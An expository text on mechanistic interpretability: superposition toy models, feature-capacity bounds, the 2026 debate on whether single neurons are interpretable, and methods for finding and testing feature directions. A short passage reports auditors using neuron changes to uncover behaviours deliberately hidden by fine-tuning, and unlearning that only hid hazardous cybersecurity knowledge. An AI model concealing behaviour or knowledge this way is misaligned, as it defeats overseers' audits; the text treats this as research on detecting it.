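In a linear network, the random starting weights determine a feature's direction, so it would be a coincidence if that direction ran along the axis of a single neuron. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately gives the layer a privileged basis, so training can favor some directions over others. If training aligned every feature with a neuron, researchers could study a network one neuron at a time, without searching for directions. For several years, many researchers considered that approach hopeless for language models. In late 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire and at Anthropic published evidence that single neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed.

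### When training lines features up with neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data, which let them decide what the features were. In one experiment, the network had to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. ReLU neurons can do this in pairs, because

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

A network with three inputs and six hidden neurons learned exactly this solution, with two neurons for each input.

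Turning the neurons by 45° would prevent the network from computing the absolute value of $x_1$ correctly. Suppose a network has two inputs and four neurons, which respond to inputs along $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ instead of along the axes. The table gives the neurons' activations on four inputs, together with the correct value of $|x_1|$.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Neuron activations | Correct output |
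|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 |

The activations in the top two rows add up to $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, and so do those in the bottom two. Any weighted sum of the activations therefore has the same total over the top two rows as over the bottom two, even with a constant added. The correct totals are 2 and 0, so no choice of output weights gives the correct outputs. A rotation of the residual stream is harmless because the neighbouring weights can undo it, but the rotation here changes which functions the neurons compute, and the later weights can't undo that.

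Features need not line up with neurons if the network can do without the nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with a hidden ReLU layer only to reproduce its inputs. When they gave the neurons biases (constants added before the ReLU), training made the biases positive. This kept the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing, so the neuron axes lost their special role.

A shortage of neurons can also break the alignment between features and single neurons. In networks that computed the absolute values of 100 inputs with only 40 neurons, each neuron handled a single input when the inputs were often nonzero, and most inputs were ignored. When nonzero inputs were rare enough, neurons began to handle several inputs each. At intermediate frequencies, a single network contained both kinds of neuron, and those that handled the most important inputs tended to handle only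 one.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example, in an image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A later layer cannot distinguish a cat from a car using this neuron alone.

One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some features have to share neurons. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity. Features can be perpendicular to one another without lying along the neurons' axes. In the earlier example with French and legal texts, both neurons responded to both features, but there was no superposition because the network had two dimensions for two features. Features that the network represents nonlinearly can also produce polysemantic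 neurons. The cat-and-car neuron is therefore consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it.

### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model with which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition compresses a list of features and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Each entry of $x$ is one feature. It is 0 with probability $S$, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network writes feature $i$ into the smaller hidden layer along column $i$ of $W$ and reads it back along the same vector. The loss is the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the features Elhage and colleagues designated as more important.

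Without the ReLU, the network does best by storing only as many features as it has dimensions. Given 20 features and five dimensions, it learns the five most important and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same when the features are usually present, but when they are rare it stores extra features by using directions that are not all perpendicular.

Five equally important features in two dimensions form a pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. The cosine of 72° is 0.31 and that of 144°, the angle between features that are not neighbours, is −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, then

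$$W^\top W x = (1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31).$$

The two neighbours seem to be partly present. Adding a bias of −0.31 to every output gives $(0.69, 0, -1.12, -1.12, 0)$, and ReLU sets the negative numbers to 0. In the result, $(0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, only the right feature is nonzero, though its value is 0.31 lower than before.

Trained networks lengthen the vectors to make up for the strength lost to the negative bias. If every vector is about 1.2 units long and the bias is −0.45, a feature of strength 1 comes back at full strength. The compensation is imperfect, because a feature of strength 0.5 comes back as only 0.28.

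The scheme can fail when several features are present together. With unit vectors and the bias of −0.31, the outputs are as follows.

| Features present, each with strength 1 | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2, which are neighbours | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3, which are not | (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0) |
| All five | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

Neighbouring features happen to strengthen each other by exactly the amount that the bias removes. Features 1 and 3 point in roughly opposite directions and nearly cancel, so both disappear and feature 2 shows up in their place, even though it is absent. When all five features are present, their vectors add up to zero.

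This is why superposition needs sparse features. If each of the five is present 5% of the time, 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and about 2% two or more. If each is present half the time, 81% of inputs contain two or more. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the other three. When a single feature of strength 1 is present, the average squared error is 0.6 for this alternative and about 0.1 for the pentagon. When all five are present, the error is 3 for the alternative and 5 for the pentagon.

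Elhage and colleagues found that networks switch abruptly between such arrangements as the sparsity changes. Networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions put about two features in each dimension, pointing in opposite directions, over a wide range of sparsity. The two features interfere little because when only one is present, it pushes the other's reading below zero, and ReLU sets negative readings to zero.

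Whether features share a dimension depends on whether they occur together. In the networks, features that usually occur together tended to be perpendicular, while features that never occur together tended to interfere. Cat faces and car fronts would be good candidates for sharing a dimension, since few photographs show both up close.

The researchers supplied the features in this experiment, so they could be certain that the network stored more features than it had dimensions. The experiment does not show whether real networks do the same. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and polysemantic neurons to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the tidy geometry would.

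### How many features a layer can store

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out limits on how many dimensions $d$ a layer needs for linear probes to read the strength of every one of $m$ possible features to within $\varepsilon$. At most $k$ features are present at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. The layer writes feature $i$ along a vector $a_i$, and a linear probe reads it along a vector $b_i$.

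Each other feature $j$ that is present can disturb the reading of feature $i$ by up to $|b_i \cdot a_j|$. If all these dot products are below $\varepsilon/k$, the disturbances from $k$ features add up to less than $\varepsilon$. Random vectors can meet this condition. If every entry is $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, chosen by coin flips, the dot products between different vectors are typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and very few are much larger. Using the same random vectors for writing and reading, Garg and colleagues show that it is enough to have

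$$d = O\!\left(\frac{k^2 \log m}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a layer can store exponentially more features than it has dimensions. For a million features, with at most 10 present at once and an allowed error of 0.5, the inequality in the proof requires about 23,000 dimensions. A trillion features would need about 45,000, less than twice as many. If 20 of the million features could be present at once, the layer would need about 91,000.

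These figures exceed the residual stream dimensions of most models because they guarantee the result for every possible combination of features, including those whose disturbances all have the same sign. Usually, the disturbances mostly cancel. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 10 features present at strength 1, each of the other nine shifts a reading by about $1/64$ up or down, and together they typically shift it by $3/64$, or about 0.05. A language model can tolerate an occasional bad reading, so it could store far more features than the guarantee allows.

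No arrangement of vectors can improve much on the guarantee. For fixed $\varepsilon$, when $m$ is large enough compared with $k$, Garg and colleagues prove that the layer needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\, \log\frac{m}{k}$$

dimensions. Consider the table of all dot products $b_i \cdot a_j$. Its rank is at most $d$, whereas a table with values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 everywhere else must have a high rank. If $d$ is too small, the table has to contain many large off-diagonal entries, and some feature then has at least $k$ others that all disturb it in the same direction.

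Reading each feature with a single dot product takes roughly $k$ times as many dimensions as a nonlinear decoder needs. Results from *compressed sensing*, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that such a decoder can recover every feature exactly from on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. A neuron also has a bias and a nonlinearity, but Garg and colleagues prove that adding these to a probe doesn't significantly increase how many features a layer can store.

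They also show that interference doesn't depend on the angle between two features' writing vectors. For example, if $c_1, c_2, \dots$, $a^*$ and $b^*$ are all nearly perpendicular unit vectors, each feature can have the writing vector $a_i = c_i + 3a^*$ and the reading vector $b_i = c_i + 3b^*$. Any two writing vectors then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while the cosine similarity between a feature's own writing and reading vectors is only about 0.1. But $b_i \cdot a_i$ is still close to 1, and $b_i \cdot a_j$ is close to 0 when $i \neq j$, so the readings can be accurate. If all the vectors must have a length close to 1, such arrangements are impossible, and different features need nearly perpendicular directions.

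The theorems prove that superposition is possible, but not that gradient descent produces it. They apply equally to a layer of neurons and to the residual stream.

### The case that neurons are already clean

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car detector appeared to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature this way so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

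Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which had been another reason for pessimism. Cammarata retrained the network with the same number of neurons and the same training data, but added later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, so the original architecture was at least part of the problem.

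Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one had separate neurons for specific cars. According to the simplest account of superposition, the small networks should instead have had more neurons that mixed unrelated things.

The toy model doesn't rule this out. Most of its experiments used features that occur independently, so there was no broader category for the network to store instead. When Elhage and colleagues made pairs of features occur together and left room for only one of each pair, the network stored each pair's sum, much as a small classifier might store "car". Real concepts overlap and form hierarchies, so a network with too few neurons has options besides the pentagon arrangement.

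Cammarata reports preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Two studies from 2023 found neurons far less interpretable. In one, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and the other found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

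Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the letters and the phrase are unrelated.

The 90% figure depends on how readily one calls two things related, and people are good at finding links after the fact. It also depends on how weak an activation one counts, since weaker activations reflect looser associations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and describes the number as a rough indication.

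### Removing weak activations and testing descriptions

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many blocks of neurons called experts, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. For each token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. If a model's loss were 2.00, it would rise to 2.06, which corresponds to a drop of about 6% in the typical probability of the correct token.

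They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them, and called each group a *mode*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. This criterion is less open to explanations invented after the fact than judging whether texts look related, because it depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

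AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways.

- **Detection.** A second model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** Setting a neuron to zero damages the model's predictions. Replacing its activations with ones predicted from the description, in the range where the neuron is highly active, undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
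- **Synthesis.** Using the descriptions, a model wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is fairly easy against random text, because even a vague description such as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most other text. Simulation is harder because it requires predicting the right activation strength at each token, and the remaining 27% measures what the descriptions leave out.

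Clean strong activations are compatible with superposition, since the toy models have them too. In the network that computed absolute values, Elhage and colleagues found many neurons with a large weight on one primary feature and smaller weights on others. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from the primary feature, while its weaker ones are mixed. In the study of Qwen, removing most of the model's weak activations at once did little harm. If those activations hold secondary features, the features do little to reduce the average loss, although they could still matter on rare texts.

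In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find a model's features without labels. About 100 neurons controlled whether a verb agreed with its subject. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes these neuron circuits as also comparable in faithfulness to those built from autoencoder features.

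*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied 13 *transcoders*, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a large set of rarely active features. In late layers, nearly half of the active features were copies of single neurons. The rest changed when the transcoder was retrained from a different random start, which suggests that many of them are not fixed parts of the model. But they also included many interpretable concepts that had no matching neuron, so a list of neurons would miss some of the concepts people can find in a layer.

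Some evidence from older networks, however, favors directions over neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result may reflect early architectures as much as neurons in general.

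### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most earlier descriptions of neurons covered only what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes. They used the J-lens, a tool that interprets a neuron's output vector in terms of tokens.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", which is the author's name and part of the tool's name, John the Ripper. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like a clear example of a polysemantic neuron. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

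Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not imply that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron can still fire in unrelated contexts, as the John neuron does. Someone using the John neuron to detect questions about password cracking would get false alarms from questions about the Bible. The estimate also depends on the J-lens revealing everything important in an output vector.

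Shone and Dunlap also addressed the objection that neurons in different layers would be hard to relate if each layer used its own coordinates. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is compatible with the low cosines reported in *Geometric Evolution Maps* between a concept's directions at different depths. A vector written early can keep its meaning while later layers add more vectors related to the same concept, which would change the concept's overall direction.

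The other objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so the stored fact was distributed but still readable.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

The sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published 18 days later, reported a similar measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and determined how many neurons each model had to keep per token, instead of fixing the share of neurons to remove.

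In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, the share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
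| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These results show that clear neurons are not enough to make a large model's computation easy to follow, because a full account of one prediction would involve more neurons than anyone could read about. They don't show that individual neurons are hard to understand, since a neuron could have a clear function and still be one of 286,000 required to predict the next token.

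The reply also qualifies the 7.8% figure. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has a *shared expert*, which processes every token, and they left it unchanged. When its neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of active neurons. A rule that ranks all the neurons together keeps 12% for the same rise in loss.

Mixture-of-experts models may be unusually favourable to single neurons. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition, because a model that runs only a few experts at a time has room for more specialised neurons. But the router sorts tokens, so a neuron that receives only the tokens sent to its expert may look selective merely because those tokens resemble each other. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, grouped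 the tokens. The same check has yet to be run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised the question of which texts the neurons were tested on. One purpose of interpretability research is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where they would be most useful. The post suggests trying them on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's rules, on tokens that are known to make models behave strangely, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

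### Neurons as directions in the residual stream

Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish the MLP layer's activation space from the residual stream. An MLP layer adds the sum $\sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$ to the stream, which has the same form as the sum $\sum_i s_i d_i$ in the linear representation hypothesis. The neuron's activation corresponds to the feature's strength, and the direction of its writing vector $v_i$ corresponds to the feature's direction. So if a neuron has one meaning, that meaning has a direction in the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) accordingly treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off.

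The pentagon shows how neurons that each represent one feature can coexist with superposition. Suppose five such neurons write into a two-dimensional stream along the pentagon's five directions, and five neurons in the next layer read along the same directions, each with a bias of −0.31. If the first neuron in the lower layer has an activation of 1 and the others are at 0, the upper layer's activations are $(0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. Every neuron in both layers represents one feature, even though the stream between them holds five features in two dimensions.

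Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that typical language models close to full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Compression is needed more in the stream because, in a deep model, far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. If those neurons all had distinct functions, their writing vectors could not all be perpendicular.

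Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere, including in the neurons, would create too much noise from interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than it saved. There is some indirect evidence from parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into simpler parts. It found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

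A toy model with 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions, which suggested that neurons can compute more functions than there are neurons. It did better than a network should if it computed only 50 of the functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and found that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. This takes away one argument against Linsefors, but the network of Elhage and colleagues that computed absolute values still shows that the same neurons can help compute several functions if the inputs are sparse enough.

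Language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. The facts that Shone and Dunlap traced suggest one way this could happen even if each neuron has one meaning. If a fact depends on a combination of neurons for related concepts, it doesn't need a neuron of its own, and there can be more combinations than neurons.

Directions are still needed to describe the stream, because embeddings and attention layers also write to it and have no MLP neurons. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used neurons as a source of directions for steering. They selected neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readouts, none of which requires labelled examples. Adding the neurons' writing vectors to the stream steered models about as well as trained methods did.

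They also compared models before and after *fine-tuning*, further training on a narrower set of data. Changes in individual neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had deliberately hidden. In another test, they studied models after "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how they hid it.

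Single neurons generally recognised harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can combine evidence from the whole activation vector, including evidence too weak to be obvious in any single neuron.

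## Finding and testing directions with labelled examples

The most common way to find a direction is to choose a feature first, collect examples with and without it, and compute a direction that separates the activation vectors of the two groups. This takes little data or computation, but the direction can easily represent something other than the chosen feature, so most of the work is testing it.

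### From examples to a direction

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect inputs that differ in the feature and in as little else as possible.
2. Run the model on each input and record its activation vector at one layer and one token.
3. Compute a direction from these vectors.
4. Test the direction on inputs that played no part in step 3, preferably inputs of a different kind.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction for positive and negative sentiment using a one-line film review with gaps for an adjective and a verb. They filled both gaps with either positive or negative words and computed directions from the residual stream at the adjective. For testing, they held back 30 of their 85 adjectives and all the activation vectors at the verbs.

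The simplest choice for step 3 is the *difference of means*. With $n_+$ examples that have the feature and $n_-$ that lack it,

$$\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_- = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{x \in +} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{x \in -} h(x),$$

and dividing $\delta$ by its length gives a direction. The main alternative is a *linear probe*, which computes a probability that the feature is present:

$$P(\text{feature} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

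Gradient descent adjusts $w$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct labels, and $w$ divided by its length is the probe's direction. Statisticians call this method logistic regression.

### Why the two directions can disagree

Suppose the activation space has two dimensions and the difference of means is $\delta = (2, 1)$. Within each group, the two coordinates vary independently and follow normal distributions with variances of 1 and 0.25. The first coordinate has the larger difference but is also noisier. The direction that best separates the groups divides each coordinate of $\delta$ by its variance:

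$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(\tfrac{2}{1},\ \tfrac{1}{0.25}\right) = (2, 4),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the groups. Its cosine similarity to the difference of means is $8/(\sqrt5\,\sqrt{20}) = 0.8$. With the threshold halfway between the groups, a classifier that reads along $(2, 1)$ makes about 11% errors, and one that reads along $(2, 4)$ makes about 8%. Given enough data of this kind, a linear probe converges to $(2, 4)$.

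The probe's direction is therefore better for detection. For intervention, the difference of means is the more natural choice, because adding $(2, 1)$ to the average negative example turns it into the average positive one. The step along $(2, 4)$ that changes the probe's score by the same amount is $(0.8, 1.6)$. Adding this step instead gives the example the same score as the average positive one, but moves it too little along the first axis and too far along the second, so it doesn't land where the positive examples are.

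*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) attributes the disagreement to features whose directions are not perpendicular. If a second feature varies among the examples and its direction overlaps with the first feature's, a probe tilts away from the second direction to reduce the interference. This is also why the best vector for reading French differed from the French direction in the earlier example of the French contract.

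### What a successful probe does not prove

If a probe has high accuracy on new data, the label can be predicted from the activation vectors, but this doesn't show that later layers use that information. The probe may also be detecting something other than the intended feature.

One danger is that the probe does the work itself. A probe for parts of speech could learn that "walk" is usually a verb, and so on for every common word, without relying on any grammatical information in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it, one gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabels the whole text accordingly, and trains the same kind of probe on the result. The network cannot have represented random labels, so the probe has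 to learn them on its own. The *selectivity* of a probe is

$$\text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control has a selectivity of 25 points. If it scored 95% on both, we could learn nothing about the network from its success. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy at predicting parts of speech, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

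A control should test for the specific shortcut that a probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one of the controls shuffled labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, so they had detected more than position.

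Training a probe on random labels as a control does not show whether the original probe tracks the feature or something correlated with it. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) looked for a direction that separates reasoning problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. At first, prompt length alone predicted the correct group 96.5% of the time. After Nabi matched the lengths more closely, length was only 65% accurate, while a single direction in activation space was 99.75% accurate. A probe trained on random labels scored 49%, about chance. But a classifier that used only which words the prompts contained still scored 96%, so the direction may largely reflect mathematical vocabulary.

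### Transfer to new contexts

A better way to tell whether a direction tracks a feature or a correlate is to test it on data where one occurs without the other. How well the direction transfers depends on how closely the activation differences for the concept align across contexts, which the abstraction score measures.

Marks and Tegmark tested transfer with simple true and false statements, such as claims that a city is in a certain country, on LLaMA-2 models, which are now old. A direction that seems to track truth might instead track how probable the text is. In the largest model, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities. The correlation was −0.63 for statements with "not", because the model assigned "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that made no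 factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on some data sets in which truth and probability conflict, so probability alone cannot explain the success of the truth probes.

In the models with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Transfer improved when the training data combined statements with their opposites. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature such as "these two things are closely associated" goes with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". When the training data balances the two, this feature largely cancels out of the difference of means. Their tests could not separate truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed.

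*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed one way such a direction could form. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, detecting whether a statement is true helps a model predict later tokens. A one-layer transformer trained on artificial text of this kind first memorised individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true from false statements along a direction, and its loss fell further.

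### Three interventions

To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers change the activation vector along it and observe the output. With a direction $d$ of length 1, the three standard interventions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{steering:} \quad & h' = h + \alpha d, \\
\text{projecting out:} \quad & h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d, \\
\text{swapping:} \quad & h_b' = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b) \cdot d\big)\, d.
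\end{aligned}
$$

Steering adds a fixed amount of the feature. Projecting out, also known as *directional ablation*, sets the component along $d$ to zero. Swapping runs the model on a *base* input, with vector $h_b$, and replaces the component of $h_b$ along $d$ with that of $h_s$, the vector from a *source* input.

In the earlier two-neuron example, French had the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. An English contract had the vector $(4, -3)$, with no French in it, and a French recipe had $(3, 4)$, with 5 units of French. Swapping the French component of the recipe into the contract gives

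$$(4, -3) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (7, 1),$$

which is exactly the vector of a French contract. Projecting French out of $(7, 1)$ gives $(4, -3)$ again. Steering with $\alpha = 5$ also turns the English contract into a French one. But if we apply it to a text that is already a French contract, the result is $(10, 5)$, which contains twice as much French as any text in the example. Steering can therefore easily produce vectors that the later layers never encountered in training.

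*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses the swap to find directions. DAS performs the swap on many pairs of inputs and adjusts $d$ by gradient descent until the output changes as it should, rather than computing $d$ from the activation vectors. It can also learn several perpendicular directions at once. With these as the columns of a matrix $P$, the swap becomes $h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$.

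In one of two experiments, a network judged whether one word entails another, and distributed alignment search (DAS) found a part of the activation vector that perfectly controlled the judgement when swapped between inputs. Closer study showed that this part could be broken down into representations of the individual words. Perfect control therefore doesn't guarantee that the network represents the concept as a single unit.

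### Sentiment

Tigges and Hollinsworth's team computed the sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small in five ways, including the difference of means, a linear probe and DAS. Any two of the resulting directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.73, and the similarity between the difference of means and the probe was 0.99. A random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. The reading along the sentiment direction also depended on context. In phrases such as "You never fail", the reading at "fail" was negative in the first layer and usually positive by the tenth.

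The team then swapped the sentiment component between positive and negative reviews in Pythia-1.4B. In the table, 100% is the change in output from swapping the whole activation vector. All the directions came from the one-line template.

| Direction | Change on template reviews | Change on real reviews | Real reviews whose predicted sentiment flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
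| Difference of means | 73.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.1% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The drop from the second column to the third shows how much worse a direction can perform on ordinary text than on a tidy template. Even so, every method did far better than a random direction.

The clearest result in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and Geiger, 2024) came from projecting directions out. On real reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified with 100% accuracy, removing the DAS directions at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing the sentiment component only at commas still lowered accuracy to 82%. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the network must have been collecting the sentiment of the preceding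 words there.

Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* that sentiment vectors carry over well from one setting to another, but that sentiment only approximately follows a straight line.

### Truth

Before steering along their truth directions, Marks and Tegmark looked for the places in the model where they should do it. They took one prompt stating that Chicago is in Canada and another stating that Toronto is, and copied the residual stream from one run to the other, one token and layer at a time. The places where this changed the model's true-or-false answer included the last word of the statement and the punctuation after it, in the early and middle layers.

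They then added each direction at those places, scaled so that it would move the average false statement to the average true one as measured by the probe. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The directions came from statements about cities, and the test used statements about Spanish words. In the model with 13 billion weights, the probe's direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77. In the opposite test, making true statements look false, they scored 0.19 and 0.90. The two directions had similar accuracy as classifiers on the same statements.

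The same pattern appears in the example with $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$, where a step that makes the probe classify a point as positive doesn't reach the positive examples. The difference of means had a smaller advantage in the model with 70 billion weights, where the probe sometimes had a larger effect. Across both models and four sets of training statements, the difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons.

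In the smaller model, a control direction also scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was the difference of means between likely and unlikely text and had nothing to do with facts. This may be because truth and probability were very closely correlated in the statements about Spanish words. A causal test can therefore also succeed with a direction for a correlate of the feature, so it needs test data that separate the feature from the correlate, just as a probe does.

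### When a swap works too well

The 109.8% in the sentiment table is odd, because it means that swapping one direction changed the output more than swapping the entire activation vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between source and base, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation vector. For small changes, swapping along $d$ changes the score by

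$$(g \cdot d)(\Delta \cdot d).$$

Adding this up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives $g \cdot \Delta$, the effect of swapping everything. One direction's effect can exceed this total only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction.

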